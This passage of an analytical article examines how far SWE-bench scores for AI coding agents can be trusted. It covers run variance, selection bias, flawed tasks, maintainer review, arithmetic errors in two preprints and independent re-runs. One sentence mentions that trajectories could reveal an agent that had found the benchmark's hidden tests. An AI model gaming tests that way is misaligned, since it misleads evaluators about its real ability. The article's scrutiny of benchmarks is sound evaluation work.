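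Ghanta and Paladugu ran each Haiku setup only once, and two runs of the same setup might differ by about as much as the two-point gain from consultation. Nano's separate single run solved seven fewer tasks than its eight stored attempts did on average, which is an ordinary fluctuation. The 76.4% comes from one set of eight attempts per task, and a new set would probably give a slightly different figure.

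How much one model's score varies between runs does not reliably predict how much another's will. In 2025, Zairah Mustahsan and colleagues found that the variation depends on task complexity and model capability. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, reports three runs for each of several recent closed models. On its scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scores of the last two differed by only 0.001, far too little to rank them.

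Luck matters even more on a single task because it cannot average out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But keeping the best of three attempts did reliably produce a better program, so a few attempts can be worth paying for even when they are too few to show which system is better.

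### Choosing the best setting on the test tasks

Researchers usually try several versions of a system and report the best one. If they choose it on the same tasks that they use for the final score, that score will be too high on average. The version that scores highest is often lucky as well as good, and the luck will not carry over to new tasks.

Picking the highest-scoring of several versions creates a bias that can be larger than the differences preprints report. Suppose a team tests six equally good versions whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the six scores will be about 1.9 points above the versions' true level. With 20 versions, it will be about 2.8 points above.

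The nano preprint's 76.4% is the best of six critic settings, which differ in how many of the five votes a patch needs to stay in the running:

| Yes votes required | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 379 |
| 1 | 76.4% | 382 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 382 |
| 3 | 76.2% | 381 |
| 4 | 76.2% | 381 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 380 |

Here the bias is small. The average of the six scores is 76.2%, one task below the headline figure, and the worst setting is three tasks below it. The scores are close because every setting chooses among the same eight stored patches, so a lucky set of patches raises them all. Sunkaraneni and colleagues publish the whole table and call the comparison an offline diagnostic. Their default setting, which requires approval from at least half of the critics, or three of five votes, scored 76.2%.

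Teams can also adjust prompts or step limits on the test tasks without listing those settings in a table like this, and readers seldom learn how many versions the teams tried. Teams can avoid this problem by choosing the setting on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Splitting Verified in half would leave 250 tasks for the final score and raise its standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

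### How flawed tasks push scores together

More runs and better statistics cannot make up for faulty tasks. Suppose two systems can solve 80% and 90% of sound tasks. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every patch, the systems score 56% and 63%, and the ten-point gap shrinks to seven. If those tasks accept every patch instead, the scores are 86% and 93%, and the gap is again seven points. The margin of error does not shrink in proportion, so a real difference is more likely to look like a tie.

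OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 49 of them, the tests require details that a correct solution does not need. One task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to show type hints in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behavior that the issue does not describe. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one pull request. The tests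 cover all three, but the task description includes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

The 16% may underestimate the share for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and those tasks are the most likely to have tests that are too lenient. Ghanta and Paladugu cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests failed the developers' own test suite.

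If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score on Verified would be 83.6%, and strong systems would cluster just below it. In practice the limit is less strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen solutions in training.

Flawed tasks are probably not the main reason that the top systems tie. In Liu and colleagues' data, the top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Before any of these systems existed, human reviewers estimated how long each fix would take. They put 49% of the 285 tasks at under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51. The tasks that every top system fails therefore tend to be harder, which would be surprising if they were mostly just broken. But flaws can still affect rankings. Liu and colleagues cite an automated audit that found problems in over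 a quarter of tasks, and removing those tasks changed the order of the systems.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro used a similar method. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro based on an estimate of about 30%, which lies between the two results.

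The faults include tests that are too strict and instructions that leave out requirements or point toward the wrong behavior. Other tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. Systems may therefore get credit on Pro for some work that does not fully solve the problem.

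The Haiku preprint appeared in January 2026, before either audit, and the nano preprint appeared in May, between the two audits. Both can still use Verified to compare systems, but a tie on it is weaker evidence than a tie on 500 sound tasks would be.

### Patches that pass but would not be accepted

Even a sound test checks only how the code behaves. A project's maintainers also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features unchanged. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied this difference in March 2026 by asking four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for Verified tasks from their own projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

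The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. To measure how strict or inconsistent they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the approval rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

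Two models can tie on the tests and still differ in the quality of their patches. GPT-5 passed on 61 of the study's 95 tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models. Sunkaraneni and colleagues, like Ghanta and Paladugu, scored their systems only with the hidden tests, so their results don't show whether maintainers would accept the cheap systems' patches as often as the frontier models'.

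The study covers only three of the 12 projects and 19% of the tasks, and its margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they would normally have. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human developers, could not respond to comments. METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

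METR's results also help show how often the tests reject good work. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% measures something different. OpenAI reviewed tasks that a strong model had trouble solving and asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch. METR's maintainers judged particular patches that had failed, and a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

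## Checks that need only the preprint itself

Significance tests rely on the published figures being correct. A reader can check many of those figures in about an hour with the preprint, its earlier versions and a calculator. These checks can reveal contradictions in the paper, but they cannot prove that a result is right.

### Two versions of the nano preprint

arXiv keeps every version of a paper and lists them with their dates below the abstract. The ordinary link opens the newest one, so a reader who follows it from an old news item may see different claims from those in the news item.

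Sunkaraneni and colleagues posted the first version of the nano preprint in May 2026. In the abstract, they said that the system matched the standalone scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. In the later version's abstract, they report the same 76.4% but name no frontier model, comparing the score only with nano's own single-attempt and oracle scores. They also warn that selection can fail when the judging model has little information to use. They dropped the word "boosting" from the title. Boosting is an older technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and they had called the analogy "useful but partial".

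The comparison is still in the body of the paper, where a passage on cost lists Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking at 76.4%. But the captions now describe stronger models as "shown for context" and outside systems as "contextual, unmatched references". "Unmatched" means that the outside systems ran under different conditions.

The opening chart of the first version already showed three models above the nano system's 76.4%: GPT-5.5 at 82.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0% and GPT-5.4, the full-size model in nano's family, at 78.2%. The abstract was accurate about the two models it named, but they were not the best models in the chart. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 led the nano system by more than the margin of error of about five points, while GPT-5.4's lead of 1.8 points was within it.

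The revised abstract fits the results better than the original did. Anyone who quotes the match with Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking should say which version of the preprint it comes from.

### A summary that goes further than the paper

Many people read only a summary of a preprint. The AI education site DAIR has one for the nano preprint, *Weak-Model Critic-Comparator*. The summary repeats the claim that the setup matches the two frontier models, directly above the new abstract, which no longer mentions the match. The summary also makes two claims that a reader can check against the paper.

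One is that the method is "cheaper than calling a frontier model once", even with eight attempts. The main text of the first version gives no dollar costs. The later version gives these:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, one comparator vote per pair | 75.5% | $0.97 |
| Nano, three comparator votes per pair | 76.2% | $1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 76.4% | $1.05 |

Both nano settings score slightly lower than Claude. One costs eight cents less and the other five cents more, so neither supports a claim of clear savings. Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe the costs as in a similar range and warn that the comparison is not controlled, because provider settings, caching and budgets differ. The summary's heading refers to "lower per-call cost", which is true of almost any small model, but the nano system makes many more calls per task.

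The other claim is that the system runs the candidate patches instead of having a language model judge them. The prompts in the preprint's appendix show the opposite for SWE-bench. Neither the critic's prompt nor the comparator's has a place for test results or program output, so the critic has to trace the fault by reading.

The confusion is understandable because the first version's description of the experiments mentions tests and execution traces, and its theoretical part names execution and proof checking as possible sources of evidence. In the later version, running tests is a simple control on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Filtering the candidates with the public tests scored 75.2% there, the same as the model's judgment. For mathematical proofs, the selector did not use the proof checker's results.

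Someone who followed the summary would therefore build a different system. Eight patches per task can be read as text, but running them requires a working copy of each project.

According to the same appendix, the system cuts each issue to 2,000 characters and each patch to 8,000 before judging. The average issue fits within its limit. But the comparator's instructions mention an 11-kilobyte patch as an example, and the comparator would receive only about the first 70% of a patch that long.

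### Adding up the tables

A paper's percentages, subtotals and totals should agree with one another. Those in the nano preprint mostly do. For example, Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that the system had no correct patch to choose in 105 of its 118 failures (89.0%). That leaves 395 of the 500 tasks, which matches the reported oracle score of 79.0%.

A score on 500 tasks must also be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. The two nano scores in the cost comparison are 75.48% and 76.16% before rounding, equivalent to 377.4 and 380.8 solved tasks. The appendix contains a possible explanation. Where several subsets of the saved data are available, the analysis averages over them, and an average need not be a whole number of tasks.

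Many of the figures in the Haiku preprint also add up. The three providers' bills sum to the stated $136.34. The counts for the four advice ratings sum to 631, the number of successful consultations. Ghanta and Paladugu give reasons for the 90 tasks that only one run solved, and the counts for those reasons sum to 90.

The exception is the breakdown by repository, which covers only 442 tasks. Its twelve rows list these numbers of tasks, from Django down to Flask:

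229 + 48 + 36 + 26 + 23 + 22 + 20 + 17 + 10 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 442

The tasks that plain Haiku solved are:

163 + 25 + 21 + 16 + 11 + 12 + 9 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 278

The bottom row of the table gives 500 and 323. The other columns fall short as well:

| Column | Sum of the rows | Printed total | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 442 | 500 | 58 |
| Solved by the plain run | 278 | 323 | 45 |
| Solved by the consultation run | 291 | 333 | 42 |
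| Solved by both | 257 | 283 | 26 |
| Solved only by the plain run | 21 | 40 | 19 |
| Solved only by the consultation run | 33 | 50 | 17 |
| Solved by either | 332 | 373 | 41 |

A total below 500 can have a harmless cause. Epoch AI, for example, left out some tasks because of technical problems. Here, a script might have failed to assign 58 tasks to a repository. Some rows do seem to be missing tasks. METR's study of maintainers used 95 Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, but the Haiku preprint lists only 63 for the same three projects.

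But missing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. According to the table, both runs solved 26 of the 58 missing tasks, only the plain run solved another 19, and only the consultation run solved another 17. These add up to 62, which is four more than the number of missing tasks.

The last column also contains errors. It gives the number of tasks solved by either run, which should equal the number solved by both runs, plus those solved only by the plain run and those solved only by the consultation run. For Django that is 155 + 8 + 13 = 176, but the table gives 188. The printed figure is too high in nine of the twelve rows, by 21 tasks in total, though the bottom row is consistent.

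The effect is small for two of the scores. Calculated from the rows, plain Haiku solves 62.9% instead of 64.6%, and Haiku with consultation solves 65.8% instead of 66.6%. The effect is larger for the combined score, on which the match with Claude 4.5 Opus depends. That score is 75.1% if the last column is right but 70.4% if the three groups are right.

Ghanta and Paladugu also use these rows to report that the largest improvement was for pylint, at 20 points, and they suggest that projects like it have more of the complex issues where consultation helps most. Pylint has ten tasks in the table, so 20 points means two tasks, and the three groups support a gain of only one. They also measure the improvement from the plain run to the better of two runs, so it includes the benefit of a second attempt.

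### Counting the runs

Dividing a total by the matching average gives the number of items behind both. Ghanta and Paladugu report total and average steps, and total and average time, so a reader can calculate the number of runs in two ways:

| | Plain Haiku | Haiku with consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 44,048 | 41,620 |
| Average steps | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| **Runs implied by steps** | **666** | **655** |
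| Total time | 102.8 hours | 149.4 hours |
| Average time | 555.8 seconds | 819.9 seconds |
| **Runs implied by time** | **666** | **656** |

Both methods give about a third more runs than there are tasks. With one run per task, the averages would have been 88 and 83 steps.

Retries are the most likely innocent explanation for the extra runs. A harness may restart a task after a network error or a crashed container and log the restart as a separate run. Such restarts would not affect the score. If the harness had restarted tasks because their patches failed the hidden tests, the 64.6% and 66.6% would no longer be pass@1 scores, but nothing in the preprint suggests that it did. The totals could also include trial runs from before the main experiment. The extra runs matter for the cost per task, which is the total bill divided by 500, because the bill may or may not cover all the runs.

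The timings are otherwise consistent. The 655 consultations took an average of 293 seconds each, or 53 hours in total. Subtracting that time from the consultation run leaves 96 hours for 41,620 steps, or 8.3 seconds per step, compared with 8.4 for plain Haiku. This agreement between separate tables suggests that the figures come from real logs.

The number of consultations equals the number of runs implied by the steps. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the agent consulted about once per run, and the reported average of 1.31 consultations per task partly reflects retries.

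The stated running time is harder to reconcile. Ghanta and Paladugu say they ran the tasks one at a time and that each full run took about 72 hours. At the reported average times per task, 500 tasks would take 77 hours for plain Haiku, which is close, but 114 hours with consultation.

The whole-number check also reveals an apparent mismatch in the smaller experiments, in which Ghanta and Paladugu varied Haiku's thinking budget and the maximum number of steps. They list 100 tasks for most of these settings but report scores such as 58.2% and 63.2%. A single run on 100 tasks can only produce whole percentages. These scores are all multiples of 0.2, so they would fit 500 tasks, or the average of five runs on 100. Weighting the repositories differently could also produce decimals.

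The uncertainty about the number of tasks affects one of the preprint's conclusions. The setup reportedly solved five more tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex as the only adviser, two more with Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone, and ten more with both, which Ghanta and Paladugu call a synergistic effect. However, they list 100 tasks for each adviser alone and 500 for the pair. If those numbers are right, Codex alone raised the score by five percentage points and the pair raised it by two, which would be evidence against synergy.

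The preprint doesn't explain these discrepancies, but they are not evidence of misconduct. Ghanta and Paladugu list a public repository with folders for the patches, trajectories and token logs. Counting the patches by project would show which projects the 58 missing tasks belong to. Counting the trajectories for each task would show which tasks ran more than once, and the final steps of those trajectories might show why.

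### Dates and interests

A preprint's evaluation should also have been possible on the dates it reports. Ghanta and Paladugu say their evaluation ran from 28 November to 12 December 2025. A table of models from the company Quesma lists 17 December beside Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 18 December beside GPT-5.2 Codex. If these are release dates, both of the models used as advisers came out after the evaluation ended.

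The two could have had early access, or the stated period could cover only the plain run, which did not use the advisers. The period could also be wrong. The providers' release announcements would confirm the dates, and the timestamps in the token logs would show when the consultations took place.

The statement of interests near the end is also worth reading. It discloses that Ghanta works for Polydev AI, which makes the consultation server that the preprint evaluates. This is a reason to look for a test by someone without a stake in the product, but not to dismiss the figures.

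### What peer review and an audit trail would add

Peer review might have caught many of these problems, because referees read the same text and can add up a table in minutes. However, they do not normally rerun the experiments, so they can miss faults that appear only when someone runs the code. The original SWE-bench paper went through peer review for ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, but Ghanta and Paladugu cite later work that found 345 incorrect patches the benchmark had counted as passing.

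Published criticism does not necessarily change how people use a benchmark. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that peer-reviewed papers had described leaked tasks and faulty answers for years before OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. During that time, its scores appeared in product launches and sales presentations. Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model, unaware that some tests checked for requirements missing from the task descriptions.

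Ganhotra's remedy is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a separate score for that part.

The rule would also apply to companies' private benchmarks, where readers currently have the least information. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't say what the test contains or how anyone checked it. Both preprints disclose far more. A reader can find the errors in the Haiku preprint's tables only because Ghanta and Paladugu printed the full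 breakdown.

Preprint authors cannot meet the whole standard by themselves. A second score that counts only the sound tasks would be especially useful for a claimed tie, since flawed tasks can narrow the gap between two systems' scores. But to calculate it, authors need to know which tasks are flawed, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its audit findings without labels for individual tasks. With those labels and a list of the tasks each system solved, anyone could recalculate the scores in minutes.

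An audit trail would itself need checking. The Haiku preprint has a reproducibility checklist of eight items, including the released trajectories and a "transparent and complete" cost breakdown. All eight are ticked, but none covers whether the tables add up.

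## Running the result again independently

A preprint's tables can agree with one another perfectly and still describe a result that nobody else can obtain. To find out, someone other than the authors has to repeat part of the work. There are four ways to do this, and each needs different material from the authors:

| Check | What the outsider does | What the authors must release | What it can show |
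|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Runs the hidden tests again on the original patches | All patches, including rejected candidates; the versions of the benchmark and scoring program; the container images | Whether the patches earn the reported score |
| Re-running | Generates new attempts with the authors' code | All of the above, plus the code, prompts, exact model versions, reasoning effort, temperature, limits on steps and tokens, rules for retries, and dates of the runs | Whether the system scores about the same again |
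| Rebuilding | Writes a new program from the description | Every step of the method, with its prompts and settings; trajectories to compare with | Whether the method works without unreported details of the original code |
| New tasks | Runs the system on tasks from outside the original test | Code that works on other projects; a list of the tasks used for tuning | Whether the result extends beyond the benchmark |

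Re-scoring is the cheapest check because it needs no model calls. A container image is a saved copy of a project together with the software it needs, so anyone who has the images can apply the patches and run the tests. For the Haiku preprint, this would show whether the two runs solve 373 tasks between them. Stored results can answer other questions too. Liu and colleagues used only stored results to compare leaderboard submissions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a kind of re-scoring in which maintainers, rather than tests, judged the patches.

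Readers need a system's trajectories to see how it arrived at a patch. These would reveal, for example, an agent that had found the hidden tests. Trajectories also remain available after access to a model ends. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly process their own output, comes with 3.3 gigabytes of them. Readers are supposed to use these files to reproduce the paper's exact numbers. Generating new output tests only whether the same procedure gives comparable results, because the companies that host the models may change the models. The release also includes a file that checks 103 numerical claims against the data. A similar file for the Haiku preprint would probably have caught the errors in its breakdown by repository.

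Re-running produces new patches, so the score will rarely be identical. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends setting a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations from the reported average. Scores typically vary by 1.5 points between runs, so one new run should land within about four points of one original run. A re-run also repeats any flaw in the method. The Haiku preprint's code would probably give a combined score near 74.6% again, because the hidden tests would still choose between the patches.

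A reader can rebuild the nano preprint's selector because Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the prompts, the number of votes and the tie-breaking rule. Rebuilding takes more effort than re-running, but it can reveal that a result depends on something the authors did without realizing it.

A score may change on new tasks only because they are harder or easier. *APEX-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software work, has 50 public tasks and 200 private ones. The same models averaged 40.7% on the public tasks and 27.9% on the private ones. Developers may have tuned their models on the public tasks, or those tasks may be easier. A fair test therefore runs both the cheap setup and the frontier model on the new tasks.

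An independent rerun also needs enough tasks. In a trial by the testing firm Vals AI, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna solved 23 of 48 tasks and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24. Without a task-by-task comparison, the margin of error on that difference is about 20 percentage points either way.

### What authors tend to leave out

Many papers do not give enough detail for a re-run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives the original SWE-bench paper half marks for naming its models but omitting the temperature, the random seed, the software that ran the open model and the date of the evaluation. The SWE-bench paper gets no marks for cost, because it reports the computing time for training a model but not the cost of running the benchmark. It predates most of today's harnesses, and the audit did not cover later papers that report SWE-bench scores.

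Sometimes even the authors don't know exactly which model version they tested. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) tested three commercial coding agents and recorded each program's version and the model name it displayed, such as "Sonnet 4.5". It warns that the authors could not verify which exact model version was behind each name.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller record. The team, from Amazon's cloud division, built a harness called Simple Strands Agent and ran it with 38 models on four benchmarks. Each of their 80 configuration files specifies the model, prompt, tools and reasoning settings. The file for Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified sets a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens and includes the date 20251001 in the model name. They ran every model five times and counted crashes as failures.

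### One model, several honest scores

Their results can be set beside those of Vals AI, which ran 88 combinations of model and harness on Verified, nearly all in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) lists the score and cost per task for most of them. The last column of this table gives the figures that appear in the two preprints:

| Model | Developer's figure | Gupta and colleagues | Vals AI | The two preprints |
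|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 72.6% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | – | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 76.2% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 80.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% and 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.0% | 64.6% | 33.6% | – |

Vals AI's results support the nano preprint's baseline and comparison scores. The preprint's eight attempts per task average 68.4%, and Vals AI's single run scored 69.8%, an ordinary difference between runs. The scores that Sunkaraneni and colleagues quote for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking are the same as Vals AI's, so they probably come from there. However, Vals AI tested single models, not systems that choose among several attempts, so it did not check the 76.4% score for nano with selection.

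For the Haiku preprint, the independent results are less favorable. Vals AI's run of Haiku alone scored 66.6%, the same score Ghanta and Paladugu report for Haiku with two advisers. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran Haiku alone with high reasoning effort and got 70.0%. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed that run because the labs had not reported the scores themselves. Consultation gained Ghanta and Paladugu two points, less than the difference between different teams' runs of Haiku alone. One of the advisers, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.8% alone with high reasoning effort in the February run, which is more than the combined 74.6%.

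The comparison model's score also depends on who runs it. Ghanta and Paladugu's 74.6% matches the 74.4% that Claude 4.5 Opus scored in the minimal harness in December 2025, but it is about six points below both Anthropic's own figure and the average of Gupta and colleagues' five runs. Ghanta and Paladugu's abstract should therefore say that their result matches Opus in the minimal harness.

Company announcements have the same weakness. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the numbers in four launches from a single week and found that the companies had copied many of their rivals' scores from one another or from public leaderboards. Companies often run the new model afresh with carefully chosen settings but use existing scores for its rivals. On the AutomationBench test, Anthropic reports 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, and Meta reports 50.3% for the same model.

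### Where the differences come from

The harness usually matters most. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing it can shift scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Gupta and colleagues found that models respond differently to the same instructions and tools. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls improved their balance between thinking and acting, but the same prompt made Gemini and Grok models send empty calls until they reached the target. GPT models tend to edit code with a particular patch command, while Grok did better with separate tools for viewing and editing.

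Even a minimal harness changes over time. Release 1.x of mini-SWE-agent searched the model's text output for commands, while 2.x uses the model's built-in tool calling. The SWE-bench team also set the temperature to 0 in the older runs where the model allowed it, and leaves it unset in the newer ones.

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one, so a benchmark score can depend on which company ran the model. Epoch AI sent identical science questions to several hosts and got different scores. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. One did not receive the reasoning effort setting correctly, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. These problems were more common with newly released models than with established ones, and new models are the ones people most want independent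 results for.

Time limits can have a similar effect. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note that a trial lasting ten minutes with a small, fast model may take an hour with a larger one, even with the same number of steps. With the same limit for both, the slower model would fail tasks it could have solved, so they multiplied the normal limit by 2 for models with 8 billion parameters and by 16 for those with 32 billion, up to a maximum of two hours.

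A provider can update or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original run. Open weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### How Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI's documentation shows how many choices go into a single score. Its harness gives models a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. After each step, it shows the model how many tokens remain.

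Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, mostly because their tests need network access or because the old project code is incompatible with the specified software. Epoch AI estimates that this barely changes scores. For example, GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard would go from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect could in principle be larger. A system that solves 382 of the 500 tasks scores 76.4%, but its score on the remaining 484 could be anywhere from 75.6%, if it had solved all 16 dropped tasks, to 78.9%, if it had solved none. The upper extreme is unlikely, because models on an earlier version of the leaderboard had, between them, solved 11 of the 16.

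OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, then repaired the other 11 and returned to using all 500. A preprint that compares its score with one of these should state which tasks the other score covers and, if possible, report its own score on the same tasks.

Epoch AI limits each attempt to 2 million tokens of new input and output and 20 million tokens of repeated input. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work so far. Epoch AI has seen this happen only in unusual cases, such as a model stuck in a loop. The SWE-bench team instead allows 250 steps and $3 per task. A dollar limit lets a cheap model use more tokens than an expensive one, so it can slightly favor the cheap model.

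Before each attempt, Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix. It also numbers every revision of its setup. It numbered the February 2026 upgrade 2.0.0 and removed older results from its default chart. Two smaller revisions followed within a day, one of which fixed a mistake in counting the reasoning tokens of Google's models. A preprint that quotes an Epoch AI score should therefore give the version as well as the date.

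### Who re-runs results, and what it costs

The SWE-bench team, Epoch AI, Vals AI and a Princeton group that maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) all run models themselves. The official SWE-bench leaderboard marks runs that the SWE-bench team performed or directly checked, and HAL marks results that its own team has reproduced. A score without such a mark comes from whoever submitted it.

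A single run can be cheap. In August 2025, the SWE-bench team ran GPT-5 mini on all of Verified in about an hour and a half for $18, and published the command, prompt and limits so others could repeat the run. Vals AI's separate run in the same harness scored 60.8%, close to the 59.9% on the team's leaderboard. A current equivalent is GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 93.0% on Vals AI's list of September 2026. At the listed 4 cents per task, all 500 tasks would cost about $20.

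One run costs about $50 for GPT-5.4 nano, $185 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $525 for Claude Opus 4.5 at the same list's prices. Repeating the full nano system, with eight attempts per task and three comparator votes per pair, would cost about $550 at the $1.10 per task that Sunkaraneni and colleagues give. These sums are small for a laboratory but may discourage an unpaid reader, especially since one run is rarely enough.

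*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks, mostly from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at roughly $800 in model fees. Testing many agents costs much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a total cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks.

To save money, HAL uses only 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, a subset it calls *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. This gives a margin of error of up to 14 points. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%. HAL's leaderboard lists a cost of $463.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning, or more than $9 per task. Vals AI paid 81 cents per task for the same model. HAL used a more elaborate harness, and its cost figures leave out the discount for cached tokens, so they are a poor guide to what a re-run would cost.

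Independent scores on Verified will become harder to find. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores are too close to 100%, and Epoch AI now labels it "flawed".

### A score that fell short and others that held up

*daVinci-Env* (March 2026) introduced OpenSWE-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and reported a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The score was the average of two runs, each with a temperature of 0.7, a 128,000-token context window and a limit of 300 steps. The runs used SWE-Agent, an older and more elaborate harness related to mini-SWE-agent.

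Raoof and colleagues downloaded the released model and used the same temperature, text length and step limit. The OpenSWE team had not published its harness configuration but sent it to them privately. The model scored 44.0%, 18.4 points below the original claim, on a 100-task subset that Raoof and colleagues chose to reflect the mix of projects in Verified.

The difference in tasks can explain only a small part of this gap. For every other model in Raoof and colleagues' results, the scores on the subset and on all 500 tasks differ by less than five points. The harness could still explain much of the gap, since they could not confirm that every internal detail matched. They say they have not been able to fully explain the gap and are still investigating. In the meantime, they left OpenSWE-32B out of their main table and marked it in the appendix, where they also print the original 62.4%.

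Raoof and colleagues did reproduce the score of another open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. *daVinci-Env* lists it at 40.2% in its results table, and they measured 40.7% on all 500 tasks, averaged over three runs. They used the SWE-Agent harness for this model too, so their installation of it was probably not broken in general.

Gupta and colleagues compared their own results with 66 published scores across four benchmarks, and describe 61 of the scores as reproduced or exceeded. In 44 cases, the published score fell within the 95% confidence interval of their result. In another 17, it fell below the interval, meaning their harness scored higher. Under a strict definition, which also counts a much higher result as a failure to replicate, they reproduced only the 44, or two thirds of the scores.

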